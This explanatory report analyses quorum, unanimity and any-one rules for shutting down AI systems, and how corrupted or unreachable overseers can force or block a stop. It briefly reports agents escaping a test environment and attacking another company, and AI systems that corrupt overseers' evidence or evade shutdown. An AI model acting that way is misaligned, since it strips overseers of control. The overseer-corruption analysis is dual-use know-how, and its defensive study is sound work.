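# Compromised, coerced or malicious overseers under quorum and unanimity shutdown rules

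## Shared authority to stop an AI system, and how an overseer can be corrupted

An AI system that acts on its own, by running code, sending messages or moving money, may have to be stopped while it is running. Legislators and engineers usually call the means of doing this a kill switch. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez also found that current law largely leaves open who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection, a question Perez calls "interruption authority".

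One option is to share the power to stop an AI system among several people or institutions, so that no one person's mistake or betrayal decides whether it is stopped. But an attacker can then look for the weakest member of the group.

Perez uses an escalator to illustrate the dangers of failing to stop a machine when necessary and of stopping it without cause. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also injure riders.

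With AI it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing national security. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known and that no one had shown any harm. Full access returned on July 1, but the two sides still disagreed about what evidence should justify a stop.

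### Five overseers and a counting device

Suppose five overseers share authority over one AI service that many businesses and hospitals rely on. An overseer is a person or institution with one vote on whether the system stops. The five are the developer's safety office, the company whose data centers run the service, a government regulator, an outside evaluator and a body that represents the users. Each holds a secret signing key, a number it can use to mark a message so that anyone can check who sent it.

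To vote for a stop, an overseer signs a stop order and sends it to a trusted device. The device checks the signature, counts how many different overseers have sent orders during the incident, and cuts the service off once the count reaches a fixed number. Overseers cannot vote against a stop, so one who thinks the service is safe sends nothing.

The fixed number is the stop threshold, written *k* of *n*: the orders of *k* of the *n* overseers together stop the system. With *n* = 5 there are five possible thresholds, and three of them have names:

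- Under the any-one rule, *k* = 1, and a single overseer can stop the system.
- Under the majority rule, *k* is the smallest number greater than half of *n*, which for five overseers is 3.
- Under the unanimity rule, *k* = *n*, and the system stops only if all five order it.

A needless stop shuts down a system that was not dangerous, and a missed stop is a failure to shut down one that was. Both terms depend on whether the system was actually dangerous, not on what anyone could have proved at the time. A competitor or an extortionist might gain from a needless stop, while a developer with revenue at stake might gain from a missed one. Forcing means using corrupted votes to cause a needless stop, and blocking means withholding them to cause a missed one. At the extremes, one corrupted overseer is enough to force a stop under the any-one rule or to block one under unanimity.

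A real scheme also has to define what counts as dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, lists qualifying incidents. They include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, and sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. The bill has no voting rule. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could issue or veto an order. The company could also shut down its own system without an order, so the arrangement comes close to an any-one rule with two members, except that the company would have to obey the Secretary's order or pay up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to *What even is an AI kill switch?*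 (Hall, 2026).

### Full consensus or unilateral authority

The choice between thresholds appeared in the AI safety literature some years before these bills. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set out a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and what technical work might prevent it. One part concerns a single AI system that serves a committee or a diverse group of stakeholders. They held that the overseers of a powerful system should keep the ability to shut it down, as a fallback for when the usual ways of understanding and instructing it begin to fail. They suggested that shutting down some systems might require full consensus among the overseeing stakeholders, while for other systems every stakeholder might have the authority to order a shutdown alone. They did not work out which systems belong under which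 rule.

Their reasons for sharing control tend to favor rules closer to letting any one overseer stop the system alone. They compare shared control to a hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate if one member objects strongly enough, partly because the objection may point to a wider problem. They also imagine two rival laboratories that each fear the other will be careless. To avoid a race, each might give the other some control over its use of a new technology in return for the same.

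Critch and Krueger raise two worries about sharing the authority to stop an AI system. Stakeholders who disagree about whether the system is working properly might halt it so often that it becomes useless, and then nobody would find it worth sharing. And if society depends heavily on the system, a malicious actor with access to the switch could abuse the mere threat of a shutdown. Critch and Krueger would therefore give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable on suspicion of abuse. They add that the same concern is a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

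These warnings all concern forcing a shutdown. Critch and Krueger do not similarly warn about a stakeholder who, under a consensus rule, is bribed or frightened into withholding agreement while a dangerous system runs. Elsewhere in the agenda they describe a loosely related problem. A committee member who is suspicious of the system may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the committee might reject the proposal and the system might learn of it and make itself harder to stop.

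### What an attacker gains from each kind of corruption

A corrupted overseer is one whose vote serves an attacker. Types of corruption differ mainly in whether they let the attacker produce a false stop order or only keep the overseer silent. The comparison also includes an unreachable overseer, though not corrupted, because the device receives exactly what it would receive from an overseer who was blocking a shutdown.

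| Condition of the overseer | What an attacker gains | False stop order? | Silence when a stop is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious member | A vote to use at any time, and a seat in the overseers' discussions | Yes | Yes |
| Captured insider | A standing lean toward one party's interests | Yes | Yes |
| Bribed member | One agreed act or omission | Yes | Yes |
| Threatened member | Obedience for as long as the threat holds | Yes | Yes |
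| Key copied by a thief | Valid orders in the member's name | Yes | No; the member can still sign |
| Only copy of the key taken | Valid orders, and the loss of the member's own vote | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachable member | An absence to exploit or arrange | No | Yes |

A malicious member wants the harm or something it will bring, while a captured member may want neither. For example, the head of the developer's safety office, whose career depends on the service staying up, may sincerely come to see every warning sign as a false alarm. Capture therefore tends to bias a member's judgment in one direction, which depends on who captured them. Bribed and threatened members differ from both because they still don't want what the attacker wants, so they may try to get out of doing what they agreed to.

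A thief who copies the regulator's key can help force a shutdown by signing a stop order in the regulator's name, but cannot use the copy to block a shutdown, because the regulator can still sign. To block, the thief has to leave the regulator without a working key, which the regulator may notice.

A false order also leaves more evidence than silence. It carries a signature, so the other overseers know afterward whose key signed it. Silence looks the same whether the evaluator has taken a bribe, has lost phone signal or thinks the service is safe.

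The effect of an overseer's silence depends on the default. In the running example, the service continues unless enough overseers act, so silence can only help to keep it going. Under a renewal rule, the system instead halts automatically unless enough overseers periodically sign permission to continue. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a version in which every data-center chip would need a message from the authorities each minute to operate. Under such a rule, an unreachable overseer can contribute to a needless stop even when there is no attacker.

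The table does not cover honest overseers who are deceived. Perez points out that a capable AI agent can corrupt the evidence overseers use to decide whether to stop the system. Overseers who believe false evidence may sign or stay silent in good faith and still produce the result an attacker wants.

### Byzantine faults

A standard way to reason about a participant who might do anything comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of a Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, and their generals, who can communicate only by messenger, must agree on a common plan. Some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal ones follow the agreed procedure, the traitors "may do anything they wish", and the procedure has to work regardless. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent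 and colluding with other faulty participants. The usual, milder assumption is that a faulty computer may fail to respond but never responds wrongly. Lamport and colleagues grant that this assumption makes reliable systems cheaper to build, but they reject it where extremely high reliability is needed.

The milder assumption fits only the overseer in the table who is merely unreachable. Whoever sets the stop threshold cannot know years ahead whether the evaluator will take a bribe, or whether the payer will want to cause a stop or prevent one. A guarantee that holds against arbitrary behavior holds against every motive, so nobody has to guess the motive. However, the Byzantine model is pessimistic. It treats a threatened regulator as perfectly obedient to the person making the threats, even though the regulator would gladly betray that person, and it leaves out the cost of a bribe.

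The same three researchers had introduced the problem, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Lamport later recalled that he wanted a story to attract attention to the problem, and that he changed the generals from Albanian after a colleague pointed out that some readers might be Albanian.

The best-known result about the generals does not apply to the five overseers. If messages are unsigned, the generals can reach agreement only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. The commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but one lieutenant tells the other that the order was to retreat. The second lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave conflicting orders or the first lieutenant is lying. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025)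 applies the corresponding bound, at least 3*f* + 1 components to withstand *f* faulty ones, to unreliable AI components that check one another. The difficulty arises because a traitor can tell different people different things and there is no trusted intermediary. In the running example, every order goes to one device that everyone trusts to count, so the stop threshold is what matters.

Lamport and colleagues offer a reassurance about majority voting that does not apply to shutdown decisions. They observe that a few traitors can swing a majority only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That may be fair for a battle plan on which good generals differ. But if an AI system is dangerous and the honest overseers split because the evidence is unclear, failing to stop it does as much damage as it would if the evidence were clear.

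### Authentic votes, an honest counter and a working switch

The running example rests on three assumptions, which keep attention on the people who vote.

We assume that nobody can produce a valid order in an overseer's name without that overseer's key, and that every order an overseer sends arrives. Lamport and colleagues make a similar assumption about signed messages, but only for loyal generals. They allow one traitor to forge another's signature, since traitors may be working together. Similarly, an overseer whose key a thief has copied counts as corrupted, even if the overseer is honest.

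This analysis assumes that no attacker controls the device that counts the overseers' orders. An attacker who did could ignore five genuine orders or invent five false ones without corrupting any overseer. Replacing the device with five machines, one per overseer, would remove that single target but bring back the generals' problem of reaching agreement.

One assumption is that the service halts when the device signals it to. Of the assumptions, this is the hardest to meet for AI. It comes closest to holding where one company runs the system on its own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if Control Room itself goes down. Elsewhere, the order may have to go through other parties. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever has technical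 control of a given switch the "intervention owner" and notes that this may not be the developer. The AI system may also have moved beyond the switch's reach. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about seven hundred OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

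## How many corrupted overseers each rule withstands

If votes are authentic, the counter is honest and the switch works, an attack's success depends on how many overseers the attacker controls and how many signatures a stop order needs. Suppose for now that honest overseers never misjudge, so all of them sign a stop order when the system is dangerous and none of them signs when it is not. A rule's tolerance is the largest number of corrupted overseers with which it still gives the right result. Each rule has one tolerance against forcing a stop and another against blocking one.

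Honest overseers don't order a stop when the system is not dangerous, so an attacker who wants to force one has to get all *k* orders from corrupted overseers. The tolerance against forcing is therefore *k* − 1 corrupted overseers.

An attacker who wants to block a stop keeps the corrupted overseers silent while the honest ones sign. If *b* overseers are silent, *n* − *b* orders arrive, and the system still stops as long as *n* − *b* is at least *k*. The rule therefore withstands up to *n* − *k* silent overseers, and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. For five overseers the numbers are these:

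| Stop threshold | Corrupted overseers needed to force | Tolerance against forcing | Corrupted overseers needed to block | Tolerance against blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any-one) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The two tolerances always add up to *n* − 1, since (*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*) = *n* − 1. Raising the threshold by one increases the tolerance against forcing by one and reduces the tolerance against blocking by one. Increasing both tolerances requires adding overseers.

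Safety engineers use the same formulas for automatic shutdown systems in industrial plants, where a valve closes once *k* of *n* sensors report danger. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives a tolerance of *n* − *k* for failures to shut down and *k* − 1 for shutdowns without cause. With three sensors and a threshold of two, the system withstands one fault of each kind. Adding a fourth sensor lets it withstand either a second silent sensor, if the threshold stays at two, or a second false alarm, if the threshold rises to three, but not both. The count is the same for overseers, who may fail deliberately, because a tolerance already covers the worst choice of which ones fail.

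To withstand *f* corrupted overseers in both directions, a rule needs *k* − 1 ≥ *f* and *n* − *k* ≥ *f*. The threshold must therefore lie between *f* + 1 and *n* − *f*, which is possible only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. Three overseers with a threshold of two withstand one corrupted member, and five with a threshold of three withstand two. With five overseers, thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 all withstand one. The bound need not cover *f* overseers who force a shutdown and another *f* who block one, because at any moment the system is either dangerous or not, so only one of the two errors is possible.

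A copied key counts only toward forcing a shutdown and an unreachable overseer only toward blocking one, so an attacker's totals for forcing and blocking can differ. If a thief has copied two of the five keys and a third overseer has lost contact, a majority rule still gives the right result in both cases, because the thief is one order short of forcing a needless shutdown and four overseers can still order a needed one.

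The formulas also depend on the device counting different overseers, not just signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a program that requires *k* of *n* signatures to govern halts of AI agents. With three registered key holders, the program refused submissions with too few signatures, and an attacker who held one key and forged a second signature also failed. The program caught the duplicate in all 1,000 runs in which the attacker tried to count one key twice. These tests apply to forcing but not to blocking, where the attacker submits nothing for the program to check.

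A rule's tolerance is the number of corrupted overseers it can survive, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to corrupt that many. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) criticize the designers of fault-tolerant computer systems for promising perfect behavior up to *f* faults and nothing beyond. They propose giving each machine its own probability of failing and calculating the reliability of the whole system from these. They extend this to trust between parties, where a partner under a long-standing contract might get a low probability and a member from an enemy state a high one.

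Their arithmetic also applies to overseers. If each of five overseers has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 1 in 100,000. One corrupt overseer is enough to defeat the any-one rule, or unanimity in its weaker direction, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Frank and colleagues also found that nine machines that each fail 8% of the time are as reliable under majority voting as three that each fail 1% of the time. A larger board of less trustworthy overseers could therefore, in principle, be as reliable as a small board of very trustworthy ones, provided that nothing corrupts several overseers together.

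### Why distributed computing often requires 3f + 1

A bound of 3*f* + 1 participants, like the one for the Byzantine generals, would require seven overseers instead of five to withstand two corrupted ones. This bound applies when several machines each keep their own count and must never accept contradictory results.

Suppose each overseer runs a counting machine in place of the single trusted device, and the machines can accept either "stop" or "continue". A result takes effect once a quorum of *q* machines has signed it. An honest machine signs only one result, but a corrupted machine can send a signature for "stop" to some machines and a signature for "continue" to others.

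Kouznetsov, Bhattacharjee and Rodrigues (2007), in *Large-Scale Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derive the requirement from the overlap between two quorums. Two groups of *q* machines drawn from *n* must have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. If corrupted machines could make up the whole overlap, one group might accept "stop" while the other accepted "continue". To rule that out, the overlap must contain at least one honest machine:

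2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

The machines must also be able to reach a result when all *f* corrupted ones stay silent. They cannot simply wait for the missing replies, because a silent machine looks the same as one with a slow connection. The quorum therefore cannot be larger than the number of honest machines:

*q* ≤ *n* − *f*

Putting the largest permitted quorum, *n* − *f*, into the first condition gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* ≥ *f* + 1, which simplifies to *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

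Three machines are too few to withstand one corrupted machine. With a quorum of two, the corrupted machine can join one honest machine in accepting "stop" and the other in accepting "continue". With a quorum of three, it can prevent any result by staying silent. Adding a fourth machine and keeping the quorum at three solves the problem, because any two quorums then share at least two machines, at least one of which is honest.

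The size of the quorum matters as much as the number of machines. deVadoss and Artzt describe a system of five AI modules built to withstand one faulty module, and suggest acting once three or four of them agree. The overlap condition requires four, because two groups of three may share only the faulty module and so could reach contradictory results.

A needed stop does not raise this difficulty if overseers can order the service to stop but cannot order it to continue. Suppose each of the five machines controls part of the service and follows a single rule: when it receives valid stop orders from *k* different overseers, it halts its part and sends copies of the orders to the other machines. Each part keeps running only because its machine has not yet received enough stop orders.

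Suppose a majority rule requires three orders to halt the machines. Two honest overseers have signed, and a corrupt regulator sends the third order to only one machine, hoping that the others will keep running. That machine halts and forwards all three orders. The other machines check the signatures themselves and halt too, though perhaps at slightly different times. The regulator's signature is therefore in effect a vote to stop every machine, and no message can make an honest machine treat the three orders as missing.

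So the requirement stays at 2*f* + 1 overseers. The argument assumes that forwarded orders eventually arrive. A corrupted machine could still keep its own part of the service running, but that is a failure of the switch, not the vote. The argument would no longer hold if overseers could cancel a stop order or order a restart, because two machines could then hold valid but contradictory instructions.

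### Separate thresholds for the two kinds of failure

The derivation of 3*f* + 1 uses one number, *f*, for both kinds of failure, though it could use a different number for each. Researchers in distributed computing distinguish safety, the property that honest machines never accept contradictory results, from liveness, the property that they eventually reach one. These terms are awkward for AI oversight because a missed stop, the failure most people would call unsafe, is a failure of liveness, since something that should have happened did not. A needless stop corresponds to a failure of safety.

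Kouznetsov and colleagues used larger quorums to trade liveness for safety. With ten machines and a quorum of nine, the machines never accept contradictory results even if seven are corrupt, but two silent machines can prevent any result. If all ten must agree, nine corrupt machines cannot produce a contradiction, but one silent machine can prevent any result. A unanimity rule for ten overseers likewise tolerates nine corrupt overseers for safety and no silent ones for liveness.

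Frank and colleagues quantified a milder version of this trade-off, using machines that each fail 1% of the time. Moving from four machines with a quorum of three to five with a quorum of four made contradictory results at least 42 times less likely, but failures to reach a result became 1.67 times as likely. The conventional fault tolerance, *f*, does not reflect either change because it is one in both cases.

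*Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) sets separate thresholds for safety and liveness, and sets each separately for networks that deliver messages within a known time and networks that may delay them. One of the paper's protocols keeps its results consistent with nearly two-thirds of the machines corrupt, as long as messages arrive on time. That protocol's other three thresholds are one-third.

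*Hierarchical Consensus*, by Antonino, Durand and Roscoe, gives the limit for networks with unpredictable delays. If *n* machines keep their results consistent with up to *s* of them corrupted, and also still reach a result with up to *l* corrupted, then *s* + 2*l* must be less than *n*, even if every message is signed. Setting both *s* and *l* to *f* gives 3*f* < *n*, the familiar requirement of at least 3*f* + 1 machines.

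They also cite a weaker limit from Momose and Ren, *s* + *l* < *n*, for broadcasts whose results come with a proof that any outsider can check. In such a protocol, receiving the proof is equivalent to accepting the result. A bundle of *k* signed stop orders is a proof of this kind. When *l* participants stay silent, the remaining *n* − *l* must be able to assemble a proof, but *s* corrupted participants acting alone must not be able to, so *n* − *l* must be larger than *s*. A stop threshold reaches this limit exactly, since its tolerances add up to *n* − 1.

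Much of this work covers only half of the possible stop thresholds because it assumes that safety deserves at least as much protection as liveness. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) sets aside every design in which liveness withstands more corrupted machines than safety does, since a payment record that keeps growing but contradicts itself is of doubtful use. It adds that operators can restore liveness fairly easily by removing the corrupted machines, whereas once a contradiction occurs, safety has already been broken.

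That reasoning suits payments, where an outage may do less harm than letting someone spend the same money twice. It does not settle which shutdown rule to use for AI. The any-one and 2-of-5 rules are both in the range that Neu and colleagues set aside, and a dangerous system may do lasting damage before anyone can replace the overseers blocking a stop.

Their own proposal lets each user of a payment network choose a different balance between the two tolerances. Customers of the AI service could similarly decide for themselves when to disconnect. A hospital might disconnect after two stop orders and a retailer after four. But the service as a whole either runs or does not, so the overseers need a single threshold for shutting it down.

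### Rules that require permission to run

Under a renewal rule, the system runs only while at least *m* of *n* overseers give permission. It stops when fewer than *m* do, which happens once *n* − *m* + 1 of them withhold it. An "*m* of *n* to run" rule therefore has a stop threshold of

*k* = *n* − *m* + 1

If all five overseers must permit operation (*m* = 5), any one of them can stop the system (*k* = 1), so the rule for stopping is the any-one rule, not unanimity. If one overseer's permission is enough to keep the system running, all five must withhold it to stop the system, so the rule for stopping is unanimity. If three of five must permit operation, stopping the system also takes three, which is a majority. With an even number of overseers, a majority rule for permitting operation lets fewer than a majority stop it. For example, if three of four must permit operation, any two can stop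 it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design for AI chips to which this conversion applies. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that each perform an essential operation only while holding a valid license. A circuit's allowance of operations starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a signed license arrives, and falls with every operation the circuit authorizes. Petrie prefers this to sending an "off" signal because the signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

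Petrie lists two opposite attacks on the keys that sign the licenses. A thief who obtains them can issue unlimited licenses, so that nobody can stop the chips. A saboteur who destroys every key disables the chips permanently. To guard against theft, Petrie would require several independent parties to sign each license together. If *m* of *n* parties must sign, the thief needs *m* keys and the saboteur must destroy *n* − *m* + 1. With five of five, the thief must steal every key, but the loss of any one key shuts down every chip. With three of five, the thief must steal three keys and the saboteur must destroy three. Petrie would also keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places, which makes them harder to destroy but gives a thief more copies to steal.

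Converting to a renewal rule doesn't change how many corrupted overseers can be tolerated, but an unreachable overseer now makes a needless stop more likely instead of a missed one. To keep a dangerous system running, an attacker must now obtain *m* signatures at every renewal and can no longer rely on overseers staying silent.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt the chips. A deliberate shutdown would therefore take effect only after the chips have used up the licenses they already hold.

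### When honest overseers make mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that every honest overseer judges correctly. Engineers who combine readings from several detectors drop that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the usual rules for combining yes-or-no reports. OR requires one positive report, AND requires a positive report from every detector, and *k* out of *n* requires at least *k*. These correspond to the any-one rule, the unanimity rule and the thresholds between them. For each rule, engineers calculate the probability of a false alarm when nothing is there and the probability of detection when something is.

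Suppose, for illustration, that each honest overseer signs a stop order 5% of the time when the system is not dangerous and fails to sign 20% of the time when it is, and that these errors are independent. If one of the five overseers is corrupt, the attacker controls one vote, which can be used for or against a stop, and can also benefit from mistakes by the four honest overseers.

Take forcing under the majority rule. The corrupted overseer supplies one order, so a needless stop requires false alarms from at least two of the four honest overseers. There are six ways to choose which two, four ways to choose three, and one way to choose all four:

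- Exactly two false alarms: 6 × 0.05² × 0.95² = 0.0135375
- Exactly three: 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 = 0.000475
- All four: 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

The sum is 0.01401875, or about 1.4%. Lundteigen and Rausand use the same step for industrial sensors. They calculate the probability that, once one sensor has raised a false alarm, at least *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 also do so before anyone repairs the first.

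The blocking calculation uses the same four honest overseers, each of whom signs with probability 0.8. A stop is missed when fewer than *k* of them sign. For comparison, the table also gives results for five honest overseers.

| Stop threshold | Needless stop, all honest | Needless stop, one overseer forcing | Missed stop, all honest | Missed stop, one overseer blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 100% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
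| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0006% | 67.2% | 100% |

Honest mistakes cause many of the failures an attacker would want. The 4-of-5 rule would withstand one blocker if honest overseers made no mistakes, but here it misses 59% of necessary stops with one blocker, because all four honest overseers must recognize the danger. Even when every overseer is honest, unanimity misses two in three dangerous incidents, and the any-one rule stops a harmless system on more than a fifth of occasions.

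The majority rule's tolerance of two weakens in the same way. With two corrupted overseers, a needless stop requires only one false alarm from the remaining three, which has a 14.3% chance of happening. A needed stop requires all three to sign, and they fail to do so 48.8% of the time. Blocking becomes certain only when more than *n* − *k* overseers are corrupted, but it may already be likely with fewer.

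These percentages apply to a single decision. If the overseers reconsider the service every day and make fresh mistakes each time, a 1.4% daily chance of a needless stop grows to about 76% over a hundred days. Dangerous incidents are presumably rarer, but one missed stop may be enough to cause the damage. The frequency of each error doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

### A simulation with corrupted validators

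*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) simulates attacks in both directions on a voting system for software development, in which AI agents write code and a group of validators checks each task before it goes ahead. A validator can return a pass, a warning or a blocker. The voting rules count approvals, so they are rules of permission, and the conversion above turns each one into a stop threshold.

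The simulation used five validators, and the honest ones had an accuracy of 0.7. The number of corrupted validators ranged from zero to five, with 20,000 trials for each combination. In one attack, the corrupted validators approved every task. This corresponds to blocking a stop, and a bad task that went ahead corresponds to a missed stop.

| Approval rule | Approvals needed | Stop threshold | Tolerance against blocking, by counting alone | Bad tasks approved in the simulation |
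|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.8% with one attacker |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2% with two |
| Quorum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.2% with two |
| Unanimous | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four |

The ranking agrees with the formula because rules with lower stop thresholds withstood more attackers. However, the result for the "any" rule looks wrong. If one approval is enough, a single validator that approves everything should let every bad task through, but only 0.8% got through.

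In Prifti and colleagues' system, a blocker from any validator halts the task before approvals are counted. An attacker who approves everything therefore succeeds only if no honest validator issues a blocker. If each of the four honest validators issues one on 70% of bad tasks, the chance that none does is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which matches the simulated figure. All four policies thus contain an any-one stop rule, and the vote decides only tasks with no blocker.

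Blockers also determined the result of the opposite attack. One corrupted validator that issued a blocker on every task was enough to halt all good work under all four policies. With vote counting alone, one validator could have done this only under the unanimous rule, where the stop threshold is 1. Honest errors had a similar effect in a separate simulation with three validators, each no more accurate than a coin toss. Even the lenient "any" rule refused 52.5% of good tasks, nearly all because of blockers.

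Prifti and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that a wrongly halted task is visible and requires one human review, whereas a wrongly approved one goes out unnoticed. A wrong halt does modest harm when the task is a piece of code, but could do far more when it is a service that hospitals rely on. Their system can also limit a validator to warnings, so that it cannot halt work alone. If every validator were limited in this way and the honest ones never erred, the tolerances against forcing would return to *k* − 1: four attackers under "any", two under "majority", one under "quorum" and none under "unanimous".

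## The case for letting any one overseer stop the system

The argument for the any-one rule is that overseers can switch the system back on after a needless stop, whereas the damage from a missed stop may be permanent. A later shutdown may not even end the damage. Critch and Krueger ask what shutting down an AI system would mean if it could first send a copy of its source code to another system.

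A needless stop can be reversed only if it leaves the system intact, so an order that any single overseer can give should never delete anything. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish permanent deletion from a suspension that stores the system's state and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They ask whether the law could still allow an off-switch if some future AI systems had legal rights, and conclude that it would permit suspension in almost every scenario that matters for safety, but that deletion could be harder to justify.

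The any-one rule is also the hardest to block, since an attacker has to corrupt all five overseers. One honest overseer who sees the danger can act without persuading colleagues, some of whom may be compromised. Nor does a suspicious overseer have to risk warning the system by proposing a shutdown that a committee might refuse.

An overseer who can act alone can also stop the system faster. If the five overseers would take 5 minutes, 20 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 12 hours to read an alert and sign, the any-one rule would stop the system after 5 minutes, a majority rule after an hour and unanimity after 12 hours. With a switch as fast as OpenAI's Control Room, nearly all of the delay would come from collecting signatures. Dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action, is a common defense against dishonest insiders. But the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology,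 in guidance quoted in the SL5 standard (2026) for AI security, tells organizations to weigh the risk of using it where they need an immediate response.

### How much worse a missed stop has to be

The any-one rule causes many more needless stops than a majority rule, so it makes sense only if a missed stop is much worse than a needless one. With five honest overseers and the error rates assumed earlier (5% for false alarms and 20% for overlooked dangers), moving from a majority rule to the any-one rule lowers the chance of a missed stop by 5.76 percentage points and raises the chance of a needless one by 22.51 points.

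Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous when the overseers consider it, *M* the harm from a missed stop and *N* the harm from a needless one. The any-one rule then does less harm on average when

*p* × 0.0576 × *M* > (1 − *p*) × 0.2251 × *N*

or, after rearranging, when *M*/*N* is greater than about 3.9 × (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the system is dangerous on one occasion in a hundred, a missed stop has to be about 390 times as harmful as a needless one.

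A corrupt overseer can raise or lower this ratio. If one of the five never orders a stop, the ratio falls to about 100, because the majority rule then misses 18% of dangerous incidents. If one of the five always orders a stop, it rises to about 3,600, because the any-one rule then stops the system every time. If a missed stop could kill a large part of humanity and a needless one costs a few days' revenue, the missed stop is still far more than 3,600 times as bad.

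The comparison leaves out how people respond to repeated stops. A company whose service halts at more than a fifth of its reviews may move its customers to a system that has no overseers. The any-one rule therefore needs overseers who seldom raise false alarms. If each raised them 0.1% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of a needless stop would fall to about 0.5%.

The case for the any-one rule also assumes that each overseer's failure to act is independent of the others'. That was not true of the riders on the escalator near Boston, since any of them could have pressed the button and none did. Critch and Krueger warn that involving more groups in governance can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody deals with a problem everyone knows about. Under the any-one rule, each overseer may expect another to act.

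### Consent from every major party

Critch and Krueger nevertheless propose giving each member of a diverse governance committee the authority to start a shutdown. They are concerned about what they call idiosyncratic risk-taking, where one group might accept some risk of human extinction to advance a political agenda that matters only to that group. A second group would face the same danger without caring about the agenda, so including it gives public safety another advocate. The aim is to restrain the risks peculiar to each group while leaving the groups free to take risks that most of them accept. It is doubtful that an any-one rule would leave them that freedom, since the most cautious member can stop a risk that everyone else accepts.

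Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar power for states. In their proposal, AI chips would carry a secure processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, such as three months, and every approver would have to sign the next one. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. A chip whose rules had expired would lock down, so any approver could halt all the chips by refusing to sign. In this report's terms, this is a renewal rule that requires every signature and has a stop threshold of 1.

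Their basic design avoids that outcome by letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. But under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", they also describe the opposite view as one someone could reasonably hold. On that view, AI development could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's existence, so perhaps it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent.

On this view, states have no right to expose another state to a risk it has not accepted, even if that state is wrong about the danger, so the argument does not depend on error rates. The weakness is that a state can also refuse consent for reasons unrelated to danger. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because a group of approvers could use the threat of a lockdown to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits as well as more safety.

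### Laws and products that add another person who can stop a system

A rule that lets any one overseer stop the system can also arise without anyone choosing it, as laws and products give one more person or body the power to stop it alone. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

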